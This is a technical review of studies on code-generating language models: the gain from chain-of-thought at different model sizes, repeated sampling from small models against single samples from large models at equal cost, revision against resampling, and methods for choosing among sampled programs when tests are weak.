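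The gain from thinking varies far more between benchmarks than between Qwen3 models of different sizes. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, five times each, on three sets of Python tasks. Each task in HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro involves solving a simple problem and then writing a second function that uses the solution. BugsInPy contains real bugs from open-source projects. The table also includes the same model's results from the other two benchmarks.

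| Benchmark | Without thinking | With thinking | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 31.3% | 65.7% | 34.4 | 1.44 |
| BugsInPy | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4.4 | 0.86 |
| AutoCodeBench | 31.0% | 41.7% | 10.7 | 0.47 |
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1% | 76.5% | 5.4 | 0.28 |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1% | 69.5% | 1.4 | 0.07 |

For one model, the gain from chain-of-thought ranges from almost nothing to 1.44 in log-odds. On MBPP Pro, the difference was not statistically significant in any of the five runs. Huang and colleagues used a compressed version of the model and the other teams used other prompts, but these differences are unlikely to explain a twentyfold range. Solving a contest problem often depends on finding the right algorithm, and reasoning text lets the model look for one. Many MBPP Pro tasks probably don't need that search.

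Results from studies of chain-of-thought and model size can't be pooled unless the studies use the same problems, because the gain can also depend on how hard the problems are. If a large model gains little on an easy benchmark and a small model gains a lot on a hard one, we can infer very little about the effect of size.

### Reasoning supplied by another model

Weaker models gain more than stronger ones when they are given reasoning written by another model. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same problems from six Python benchmarks. The models answered directly, after a step-by-step prompt, after reading a plan by GPT-5-Mini, or after reading long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows pass rates averaged over the six benchmarks, with the weakest model first.

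| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | GPT-5-Mini plan | DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | Gain from R1, points | Gain from R1, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.6% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 53.2% | 9.6 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.7% | 46.5% | 55.2% | 58.4% | 12.7 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.8% | 55.1% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.9% | 52.3% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 2.4 | 0.10 |
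| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 59.1% | 61.1% | 61.3% | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.0% | 54.3% | 61.6% | 59.9% | −0.1 | 0.00 |

These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores. The paper's own row of averages swaps the direct and step-by-step results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. As a result, its text gives Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's gain from R1 as 8.6 points instead of 9.6. The swap also explains why the text describes the step-by-step prompt as harmful to every model, although the prompt lowers the average for four of the six.

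Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, R1's reasoning raises the average pass rate of the 7-billion-parameter model by 9.6 points and that of the 32-billion-parameter model by 2.1. Over half of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark, MHPP, where its pass rate rises from 8.6% to 39.1%. The smaller model still gains more without MHPP, by 5.5 points compared with 0.7. This pattern does not hold on every benchmark. On HumanEval, the smaller model gains 7.9 points and the larger one 4.3, but the gains are nearly equal in log-odds, at 0.55 and 0.58.

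Jin and colleagues suggest that larger models have already learned the reasoning patterns that smaller ones need to be given. A simpler explanation is that supplied reasoning moves every model's score toward that of the model that wrote it. The six models' scores span 16 points when they answer directly and 8 points when they first read R1's reasoning. Weak models have a lot to gain because they start far below R1's level, while GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B are already close to it.

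Huang and colleagues provide direct evidence for this explanation. They gave Qwen3-32B complete reasoning texts from four models and had it write the programs with its own thinking switched off. On HumanEval Pro, Qwen3-32B solved 71.1% by itself. It solved 79.3% when it worked from the reasoning of QwQ-32B, another thinking model, which had scored the same with that reasoning.

Reading another model's reasoning can also lower a model's score. On MBPP Pro, Qwen3-32B solved 68.1% of problems unaided, but 66.0% after reading the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter model that had scored 65.8%. The drop is small, but it again brings the score close to that of the model that wrote the reasoning.

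Reasoning texts often contain the finished program, or most of it. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reasoning contains the complete function 211 tokens before the end. A model that reads such a text may only need to copy the program. If DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also contained drafts of the solution, the gains in the table partly measure R1's own ability to solve the problems.

Even for short plans, the quality of the model that writes them matters. In a further experiment on problems in 12 programming languages, Jin and colleagues kept the plan's template fixed and changed only the model that filled it in. Plans by a specially trained 7-billion-parameter model led to pass rates about 7.5 points lower than plans by GPT-5-Mini and, on average, lower than using no plan.

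In a thinking mode, a model writes its own reasoning and then turns it into code, so model size can affect both steps. Jin and colleagues supplied reasoning from a fixed source, so only the model that turned it into code varied. Their results measure how much a model benefits from reasoning it is given, and are compatible with larger models gaining more from a thinking mode.

Larger models may well be better at reading a plan. Jin and colleagues gave the same plan to a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. In 174 cases only one of the two succeeded, and in 117 of those it was the larger model. That count alone is weak evidence, because larger models also solve more problems without a plan. On HumanEval, the plan narrowed the gap between the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder from 11.6 points to 4.9.

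In 32 cases the smaller model produced a sound plan but not working code, for example because it left out an import or used inconsistent variable names. The larger model made this kind of error only 5 times.

Researchers would need to give each model in a family the reasoning written by every other size to separate the effect of size on writing reasoning from its effect on using it. Huang and colleagues gave reasoning from several models to one model, while Jin and colleagues gave reasoning to several models but took all the long reasoning from one model.

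### The step-by-step prompt

The effect of a bare instruction to think step by step has no consistent relation to model size. On the six Python benchmarks, the instruction slightly helped the two weakest models and hurt the other four. The Qwen3-Coder models lost the most, dropping 4.6 points at 30 billion parameters and 5.8 points at 480 billion.

On problems in 12 languages, the direction reversed. The prompt lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score by 2.2 points and the 32-billion-parameter version's by 0.2. It raised the smaller Qwen3-Coder model's score by 1.4 points and the larger one's by 2.2. The change in score favored the larger model in both families, which is consistent with the 2022 papers, but the effects are small.

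A few benchmarks account for much of the contrast. On BigCodeBench, which tests the use of many software libraries, both Qwen3-Coder models fell from 31.8% to 14.2%. Jin and colleagues attribute the poor reasoning to the sparse activation of mixture-of-experts models, but that does not fit well with the same two models' gains in the 12-language test. Since two models of such different sizes fell to the same score, the cause might instead be a problem with the format of their answers, which would have little to do with reasoning.

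### Thinking length

Thinking takes many extra tokens, and the number can vary with model size. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B typically wrote between 2,200 and 3,500 tokens of reasoning per task. On one HumanEval Pro problem, it wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning for a 103-token answer. Comparing results with and without thinking at one model size therefore also compares very different amounts of compute.

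If larger models also write longer chains of thought, some of their extra gain is due to length. If smaller models ramble, some of their attempts will reach the output limit (32,768 tokens in the Qwen3 coding tests) before producing a program and count as failures. Either effect could create or hide a trend with model size.

Length is also a poor measure of how much useful reasoning a model does. On HumanEval Pro, QwQ-32B scored 77.1% with a median of about 2,500 thinking tokens, while Qwen3-32B scored 76.5% with about 3,300. Huang and colleagues then truncated Qwen3-32B's stored reasoning and had the same model write the program from what remained, with thinking turned off. It solved 72.0% of the problems with the first quarter of the reasoning, 74.2% with half, 76.2% with three quarters and 76.8% with all of it.

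They found no statistically significant loss from dropping the second half of the reasoning. But the measured loss was 2.6 points, nearly half of what the full reasoning adds over a direct answer, and a real loss of that size would be hard to detect with only 164 problems.

A fairer comparison would give every model the same thinking budget, or maximum number of reasoning tokens. This is possible with Qwen3, because software can stop the reasoning at a chosen length and insert an instruction to answer immediately. Yang and colleagues found that their 235-billion-parameter model's scores improved smoothly as the budget grew. Plotting scores against the budget for each model size would show whether larger models gain more from each thousand tokens of reasoning.

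Equal token budgets still favor large models, because each of their tokens takes more compute to generate. With the same compute, an 8-billion-parameter model could write roughly four times as much reasoning as a 32-billion-parameter model.

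## Small models with many samples against large models at equal cost

A user with unit tests can generate one program with a large model or, for the same money, several with a small one. The cost ratio is the number of small-model samples that cost as much as one large-model sample. The matching number is the number of small-model samples needed to reach the large model's pass rate. The small model is the better buy when the matching number is below the cost ratio.

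One sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex model takes as many operations as 40 samples from the 300-million-parameter model. Chen and colleagues measured the smaller model's pass rate on HumanEval at 20.4% with ten samples and 36.3% with a hundred. A straight line between those points on a logarithmic sample axis gives a first estimate of about 30% at 40 samples, compared with 28.8% for one sample from the larger model. The difference is about two HumanEval problems, so the models are practically tied.

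At equal compute, a mid-sized model solves the most problems. With the compute needed for one sample from the largest model, the 2.5-billion-parameter model can generate about five samples and solves about 31% of problems. The 85-million-parameter model can generate about 140 samples but solves only about 24%. With ten times as much compute, the 2.5-billion-parameter model solves about 52%, compared with 46.8% for the largest model.

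### Code Llama at equal operations and equal time

*The Larger the Better?* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison using Code Llama, Meta's family of code models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. The models are now old, but the design is still good. The researchers gave each model as many samples as a fixed budget allowed, rather than fixing k. They measured budgets in operations and also in running time on a machine with eight GPUs, with the batch size tuned for each model.

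One sample from the 70-billion-parameter model took as many operations as 10.4 samples from the 7-billion model, and as much time as 14.2. Against the 13-billion model, the ratios were 5.3 and 8.4. The time ratios are probably higher because a large model's parameters fill memory that could otherwise hold more samples running in parallel.

Hassid and colleagues mainly compared five samples from the 13-billion-parameter model with one from the 70-billion-parameter model, and reported gains of up to 15% across five sets of problems. In their detailed scores, four samples were enough for the smaller model to lead. It solved 56.2% of HumanEval with four samples, against 46.7% for one sample from the larger model, and 62.5% of MBPP, against 57.3%. The other three sets are the difficulty levels of APPS, whose 5,000 test problems range from introductory exercises to contest problems. On those sets,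 the smaller model led by half a percentage point or less.

A user who wants only one program would normally use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. This improves the large model's single answer, but on HumanEval and MBPP, several samples from a small model still did as well or better.

These wins depend on the tests. When Hassid and colleagues ranked the 7-billion-parameter model's programs by the probability a model assigned to them, and submitted only the top one, a larger model's single greedy answer, produced in the same time, was consistently better. Lenient tests may also have inflated the small models' scores on HumanEval.

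### Why difficulty decides the winner

The 7-billion-parameter model did well on HumanEval and MBPP but fell behind the 70-billion-parameter model on APPS as the budget grew. The table gives the number of samples the smaller model needed to match 1, 4 and 16 samples from the larger one, interpolated from the published scores. The last two rows give the number of samples the smaller model could generate within the budget.

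| | To match 1 sample | To match 4 samples | To match 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3.5 | 24 | 100 |
| MBPP | 4 | 26 | 100 |
| APPS, introductory | 15 | 110 | over 500 |
| APPS, interview | 13 | 100 | over 500 |
| APPS, competition | 17 | 84 | 450 |
| Affordable at equal operations | 10 | 42 | 167 |
| Affordable at equal time | 14 | 57 | 227 |

On the two easy benchmarks, the small model can always draw more samples at equal cost than it needs to match the large model. On APPS, it takes about as much time as the large model to match a single large-model sample, but it is clearly slower at matching several.

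The reason is that a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose one sample from the large model costs as much as ten from the small one. On an easy problem, the small model might succeed 40% of the time per sample and the large one 90%. At least one of ten small-model samples is then correct 99.4% of the time, and even a perfect large model could add only 0.6 percentage points. On a hard problem, the rates might be 0.1% and 5%. Ten small-model samples then produce a correct answer about 1% of the time, a fifth of the large model's rate with one sample. The large model's success rate per sample can be fifty or more times the small model's, as in this example, only when the small model almost never succeeds.

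At larger budgets, the comparison depends more on hard problems, because both models have already solved the easy ones. The result on hard problems depends on the ratio between the two models' solve probabilities, which usually, but not always, grows with difficulty.

Brown and colleagues found the same split with Llama 3. With the same number of operations, the 8-billion-parameter model always solved more problems than the 70-billion model on the mathematics sets GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F (formal proofs). On CodeContests, the 70-billion model almost always solved more. GSM8K was easy for the small model, which had a solve probability below 10% on only five of the 128 problems. The researchers read 105 of its correct answers there and found sound reasoning in 96, so lucky guessing doesn't explain much of its success on that set.

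On CodeContests, curves fitted to these samples estimate that the small model needs about 50 samples to match one from the large model, which costs only about as much as nine small-model samples. By the same curves, nine samples from the small model solve about 5% of the problems, while one from the large model solves 8%. At a hundred times that budget, the small model solves about 16% and the large model about 22%.

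The Llama 3 results also help show whether the high matching number on CodeContests came from the benchmark or from the model family. For the same two model sizes, the matching number is about 50 on CodeContests but only about 3 on the short functions in HumanEval, based on Hassid and colleagues' scores. Some of that difference may come from post-training, because the CodeContests figure is for the instruction-tuned versions and the HumanEval scores may not be.

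Code Llama's results also give some support to the idea that larger models have steeper sampling curves. If the large model's curve were just the small model's curve shifted sideways, the number of small-model samples needed to match each large-model sample would stay constant. For Code Llama, this number rises from 15 at one large-model sample to 27 at four and over 31 at sixteen on introductory APPS problems, and from 3.5 to about 6 on HumanEval. For Llama 3, however, it stays close to 3 on HumanEval all the way to 64 large-model samples. Where the number rises, comparing model sizes at one sample understates the large model's value at a hundred.

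### Equal price on software repair

The number of operations a model performs is a poor guide to what a customer pays, especially when the model's size is secret. Brown and colleagues therefore also compared costs, at 2024 prices, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, using the same agent software for every model.

| Model | Price per attempt | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
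| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | $0.0072 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | $0.13 | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.17 | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved slightly more issues than one attempt by either competing model, at under a third of the price. The saving is much better established than the higher solve rate, because the lead over Claude is about nine issues, which could be chance, and the five-attempt score assumes that someone can identify a correct patch among the five. About 11% of the issues have tests that can give different results for the same patch, though removing those issues from the full sampling curve changed little.

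The test also favored Claude, because DeepSeek could have made 23 attempts for the price of one Claude attempt. But the result is weak evidence about model size, because prices also depend on the seller's margin and hardware efficiency, and DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design lowers its cost per token.

### A 2026 comparison without tests

Chiarotto, Li and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder at equal running time in *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (July 2026). They drew seven samples for Python and six for C# from the 7-billion-parameter model, and submitted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. They drew only one sample from the 32-billion-parameter model. They conclude in the abstract that repeated sampling lets small models match or surpass larger ones with fewer resources.

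The models filled in a missing piece of a line in an existing project, a much narrower task than writing a program. *Can Repeated Sampling Help Smaller Language Models Outperform Larger Models* (Li, 2026), the bachelor's thesis behind the experiment, gives the output length as 10 tokens. The completions were not run as code but scored from 0 to 1 on their similarity to the original text, measured by the short runs of characters they shared with it.

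By that measure, the smaller model scored 0.358 in Python and the larger one 0.314, and the smaller was ahead in all ten random groups of 150 tasks. In C#, the scores were 0.495 and 0.487, a difference that was not statistically significant. A completion can be almost identical to the original and still be wrong, for example if it has "<" where the original has "<=", and a correct completion can look quite different. Li acknowledges that the results are not evidence of working code, so they cannot confirm or overturn the Code Llama findings.

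The models had equal time but not equal computation, since seven samples from a 7-billion-parameter model take about 1.5 times as many operations as one from a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model ran on four GPUs and the smaller on one. The setting used to divide the larger model normally puts successive layers on different GPUs, which work one after another, so the extra GPUs add memory but hardly any speed. The smaller model was therefore probably less handicapped than Chiarotto and colleagues suggest. A better-optimized setup could have shortened the larger model's time, which would have allowed fewer samples from the smaller one.

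### Revising an answer against drawing a new one

A model can also use extra tokens to criticize or repair its first attempt. If this kind of revision raises pass rates more per token than fresh samples do, the comparisons above underestimate whichever model is better at revision.

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested seven prompting methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The study compared each method with repeated sampling that generated the same total number of tokens. Across 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling, and in ten the method was reliably worse. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% when it critiqued and rewrote its answer for up to three rounds. Using the same number of tokens to generate independent answers and taking the most common one gave 73.0%.

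That study tested only mathematics tasks, so its result may not hold for code. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a simple vote over the outputs does not work. Code also provides outside evidence of what went wrong, which the mathematics experiment withheld.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran the corresponding experiment on code, using the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each Qwen2.5-Coder model first wrote a greedy answer. If that answer failed, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. It saw either the original problem alone, its failed program with a bare notice of failure, the failed program with the test output, or the failed program and test output with an instruction to diagnose the error first.

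| Parameters | Fresh sample | Failure notice | Test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Fresh samples performed best at the two smaller sizes and nearly tied for first at 7 billion parameters, and they used the fewest tokens at every size. Verma attributes this to anchoring. A model that saw its failed program wrote nearly the same program again in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh samples. Showing the model the test output gave no measurable improvement over telling it only that the program had failed. The earlier gains from error messages on AutoCodeBench may also come partly from trying again.

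The penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as the model's first answers improved, and two DeepSeek-Coder models fit the same trend. This suggests that revision might overtake resampling in stronger models. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) likewise found that repair compared more favorably with resampling as models became more capable, across seven newer models on HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, four rounds of repair raised Llama 3.1 8B from 67.1% to 76.8% and Llama 3.3 70B from 82.9% to 93.3%. The gains are similar in percentage points, but in log-odds the 70B model's gain is more than twice as large (1.06 against 0.48). Both gains include the benefit of extra attempts, and the error messages came from the tests used for grading.

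An equal-cost comparison in which both models only resample may be slightly unfair to a strong large model, which could spend a larger budget on repair.

Verma's scores also allow a comparison of sizes among models newer than Code Llama. The 1.5-billion model failed 43% of the problems on its first try and had at most eight more tries at each of those, so it averaged no more than 4.5 samples per problem. One sample from the 7-billion model takes about as many operations as 4.7 from the small model. The small model therefore solved 74.9% of the problems with no more operations than the large model needed to solve 70.9% with a single greedy answer. Part of this result comes from stopping as soon as a program passed, which saved samples that a fixed k would count. The lead is about 15 problems, on a benchmark of short functions where the earlier results would predict a small-model win.

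### Choosing the size before training

So far the models already existed. A developer who expects users to draw many samples could also train a different model in the first place. Roberts and colleagues turned this into an optimization problem. Choose the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of samples k to minimize the loss L(N, D, k), subject to

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf,

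where C_train is the training budget and C_inf is the budget for each token position in use. Here the loss is the average of −ln(pass@k) over problems. In the simpler of their two models, it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

with positive constants fitted to experiments. Spending both budgets in full gives D = C_train/(6N) and k = C_inf/(2N), and leaves N as the only choice:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C_train)^β + G·(2N/C_inf)^γ.

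1. The A term falls as the model grows, because a larger model can learn more from the same data.
2. The B term rises, because a larger model uses more compute per training token and therefore sees fewer tokens.
3. Without the G term, the best size is where the first two effects balance. This is the basis of the Chinchilla rule, named after a 70-billion-parameter model, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter.
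4. The G term also rises with N, because a larger model gets fewer samples. At the Chinchilla size the first two effects cancel and the third still pushes the loss up, so the minimum must be at a smaller N.

With training compute fixed, a model with a tenth of the parameters gets ten times the data. Its ratio of tokens to parameters rises a hundredfold, from 20 to 2,000. Researchers call this overtraining, and developers already do it to make small models cheaper to run. Llama-2-7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter and Gemma-7B on about 860.

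Roberts and colleagues overtrained 21 models to check the prediction. At a training compute of 2.56×10¹⁹ operations, they compared the best of these with the best model trained near the Chinchilla ratio, using the same amount of compute for sampling. The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9% with about 27 samples, compared with 27.3% for a 455-million-parameter model with about two. The team also tried fine-tuning on three tasks. Small models kept their advantage, although the recommended degree of overtraining fell somewhat.

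All these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple and involved no code. Drawing many samples from a small model should work best under those conditions. On contest problems, each sample from a small model may be so unlikely to succeed that extra samples don't make up for the model's size. The simple formula cannot represent this, because its G term gives every model the same benefit from a given k. The forecasts also extend to training budgets of 10²⁵ operations, about 400,000 times the largest in the experiments, so they are weak evidence about how to train a large code model.

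### Costs that the formulas omit

The rule that k samples take 2Nk compute per token position ignores the prompt, and long prompts can change the outcome of the comparison. *CARET* (2026), a method for completing code inside large projects, stores the processed prompt and reuses it for every sample, so a full batch of short completions takes only about 1.1 times as much compute as one completion.

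With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and answers of 50 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model can generate about nine samples using the operations a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one, if it reprocesses the prompt for each sample. If the small model processes the prompt only once, it can generate about 1,250 samples with the same number of operations. The large model can also reuse its prompt across samples, so the small model's advantage is greatest when the large model generates only one.

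Running time depends on how many samples the hardware can process together. Independent samples can run at the same time, whereas each round of revision has to wait for the one before. A small model also needs less hardware. A 13-billion-parameter model fits on a single A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a 70-billion-parameter model at the usual precision does not.

On modest hardware, the advantage of small models can disappear after a few candidates. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) timed pairs of small models, one writing candidates and the other judging them, on one consumer graphics card. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the pair took 3.9 seconds with two candidates, 9.8 with five and 19.7 with ten, while a larger model from the same family took 6.7 seconds to write a single program. In each of five model families, the pair was faster than the larger model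 with two candidates and slower with ten. Running candidates in parallel on a second card would shorten the pairs' times.

The comparisons by operations above also assume that a small model's answer is no longer than a large one's. If an 8-billion-parameter model writes three times as much reasoning before its program as a 70-billion-parameter model, the large model uses only about three times as much compute per answer, instead of about nine. Equal-compute results from models that answer directly may therefore not hold for models in thinking mode, where reasoning takes most of the compute.

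Testing also adds to the cost, and a test run costs the same whichever model wrote the program. If one run costs as much as one small-model sample, each tested small-model attempt costs two units and each tested large-model attempt costs about ten, so the small model gets five attempts for each large-model attempt instead of nine. For a short function, the tests take a negligible share of the budget, but a large project's test suite can take longer to run than the model takes to write the patch.

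## Choosing one program from many samples

The equal-cost comparisons mostly assumed oracle selection, which uses the hidden tests to pick a correct program whenever the samples include one. Without those tests, a user may pick a wrong program even when a correct one is available. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), a study of models that turn compiled programs back into source code, reports that a random choice among 100 candidates per problem was correct 16 to 33 percentage points less often than oracle selection. Drawing more candidates would hardly have helped, because the share of problems with at least one correct candidate had leveled off by about 80 candidates.

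### How selectors work

The simplest method is to run every candidate on the tests the user can see, such as the examples in a contest problem's text, discard those that fail, and pick one of the rest at random. There are usually few such tests; CodeContests has an average of two per problem.

A model can write more tests, each with an input and an expected output, and the user then picks the program that passes the most. *CodeT* (2022) also counts how many other programs pass the same tests, and ranks a program highly when both counts are high. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026), both rules clearly beat a random choice when three large models each wrote ten programs and ten sets of tests. The weakness of model-written tests is that the model can get the expected output wrong, in which case correct programs fail the test.

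Comparing the programs' outputs with one another avoids this problem, because it requires only inputs. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, do it as follows:

1. Draw 50 programs and remove those with syntax errors.
2. Ask the model for ten kinds of input, such as an empty list, and five concrete examples of each.
3. Run every program on all 50 inputs and record each output, or the type of error if the program crashes.
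4. Put programs with identical records in the same group.
5. Return the shortest program from the largest group that never crashed, or from the largest group overall if every group crashed somewhere.

Choosing a program by agreement among samples assumes that correct programs produce the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways. This method becomes unreliable when many samples share the same mistake.

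*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to search for an input on which two programs behave differently. If the solver finds none within a time limit, it treats the two programs as equivalent. In one example, ten programs all passed the visible tests, but on the input [0, 0, −1] one returned 0 and another returned 1. The solver sorted the ten into four groups, and all seven in the largest group were correct.

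The remaining option is to rank programs without running them. A judge model can read the candidates and name the best, or a reward model trained for the purpose can score each one. The user can also take the program to which the generating model assigned the highest probability. In three of the four decompilation tests, that choice closed 21% to 35% of the gap between random and oracle selection.

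The table averages Cho and colleagues' results over seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, each sampled ten times. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests.

| Selector | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (pass@1) | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| Judge model | 76.1% | 56.9% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| Solver-based grouping | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| Oracle selection (pass@10) | 87.3% | 70.4% |

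Solver-based grouping achieved about 60% of the possible gain and CodeT about a third. Part of the grouping method's success comes from first removing programs that fail the visible examples. The judge was hardly better than chance, but each model was judging its own samples, so a stronger judge might do better.

For methods based on agreement, the choice of inputs matters more than the rule for counting votes. Jiang and colleagues tried three voting rules in 18 combinations of Gemini model, thinking level and benchmark, and found no statistically significant difference between their own rule and either of the others. Changing the source of the inputs changed the score by up to 11.3 points, and random inputs and the problem's own examples did worst. Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Test-Time Compute for Function-Level Code Generation*, also stress simple, high-quality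 signals and variety among the samples.

However, strong models have little to gain from selection on these benchmarks. On MBPP+, the best of the three rules, choosing from 50 samples, scored between 1.4 points lower and 0.6 points higher than taking the first program without a syntax error.

### The limit set by weak tests

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p per sample. Correct programs always pass the available tests, and a wrong program passes with probability f. A sample then passes with probability p + (1 − p)f. If the user draws samples until one passes, that program is correct with probability

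p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of draws does not appear in the formula, because each new sample has the same chances as the last.

| Solve probability p | f = 0.2% | f = 2% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 98% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 72% | 34% |
| 0.005 | 72% | 20% | 5% |

With perfect tests and enough samples, all three solve probabilities would lead to a 100% pass rate. Weak tests therefore lower the pass rate more for small models, which have lower solve probabilities.

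The odds that a passing program is correct are the odds for a single sample divided by f, the fraction of incorrect programs that pass the tests. In log-odds, the tests add ln(1/f), or 3.9 when f is 2%. If f is the same for two models, even unlimited sampling doesn't change the log-odds gap between them. A small model with p = 0.05 can match a single unchecked sample from a large model with p = 0.9 only if f is below about 0.6%.

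Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the success rate for k samples as the limit above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the chance that a sample passes the tests. With p = 0.005 and f = 2%, a thousand samples include a correct program 99% of the time, but the program returned is correct only 20% of the time. Tests that reject correct programs also lower the limit. Rejecting half of them lowers it as much as doubling f.

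In practice f is higher for strong models. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak chat model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. This difference narrows the gap between models but does not necessarily close it. If the weak model had p = 0.1 and the strong one p = 0.9, these values of f would give limits of 88% and 97%. Even at its limit, the weak model would fall short of the 90% that the strong model reaches with one sample.

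### Programs that pass weak tests and fail strong ones

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) estimated the accuracy a user could reach with unlimited samples and only a benchmark's original tests to choose among them. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each model, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Their estimate was the share of these programs that also passed the larger test sets.

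Weaker models had lower shares, and the share rose almost linearly with single-sample accuracy across model families. For several models, the limit was below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so no amount of sampling could have closed the gap. In a typical failure, CodeGen-6B wrote a function that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to integers. The original tests did not reveal the error because they contained only integers.

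This finding is compatible with Iyengar's because the two percentages have different denominators. Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong. GPT-4o writes few wrong programs, so even if a third of them pass, they make up a small share of all passing programs.

On a benchmark of mixed difficulty, programs that pass on later attempts are wrong more often. Stroebl and colleagues summarized Llama 3.1 8B's HumanEval results as two groups of problems. On each attempt, the model solves a problem with probability 0.87 in the easy group, which has 58% of the problems, and 0.13 in the hard group, which has the other 42%. A quarter of its wrong programs pass the tests. A passing program is therefore correct 96% of the time in the easy group and 37% in the hard one. After one attempt, the user has a correct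 program for 56% of the problems and an undetected wrong one for 11%. With unlimited attempts, the figures are 72% and 28%, although pass@k approaches 100%.

More attempts can therefore do more harm than good. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts in this example is two. In the HumanEval experiments, when the penalty was four times the reward, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the penalty was small, the best number was much higher for Code Llama.

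The size of these effects depends on the tests. Stroebl and colleagues found the pattern mostly on problems where the original tests were poor. A small model would have a much higher limit with tests as thorough as HumanEval+. The study also used tests written by people, whereas tests written by a model can be wrong as well as incomplete.

### S∗: revision and targeted inputs

*S∗* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combines repeated sampling with revision and a more careful final choice. The system draws 16 programs and has the model revise each one up to twice, using the results of the visible tests. A model then writes test inputs, and the system groups the programs by their outputs. For each pair of groups, the model writes further inputs meant to make the two behave differently. The system runs one program from each group on these inputs, and the model judges from the outputs which program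 is right. The final answer comes from the group that wins the most comparisons.

The table shows results on 511 LiveCodeBench problems. Majority vote groups 16 unrevised samples and takes a program from the largest group. The last two columns compare S∗ with one sample.

| Model | One sample | Majority vote | S∗ | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 2.5% | 10.9% | 9.7 | 2.31 |
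| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 7.0% | 11.0% | 27.6% | 20.6 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 18.4% | 25.2% | 42.7% | 24.3 | 1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 29.4% | 40.5% | 54.4% | 25.0 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 44.8% | 50.8% | 64.6% | 19.8 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 47.4% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 22.7 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 46.6% | 61.3% | 20.4 | 0.83 |

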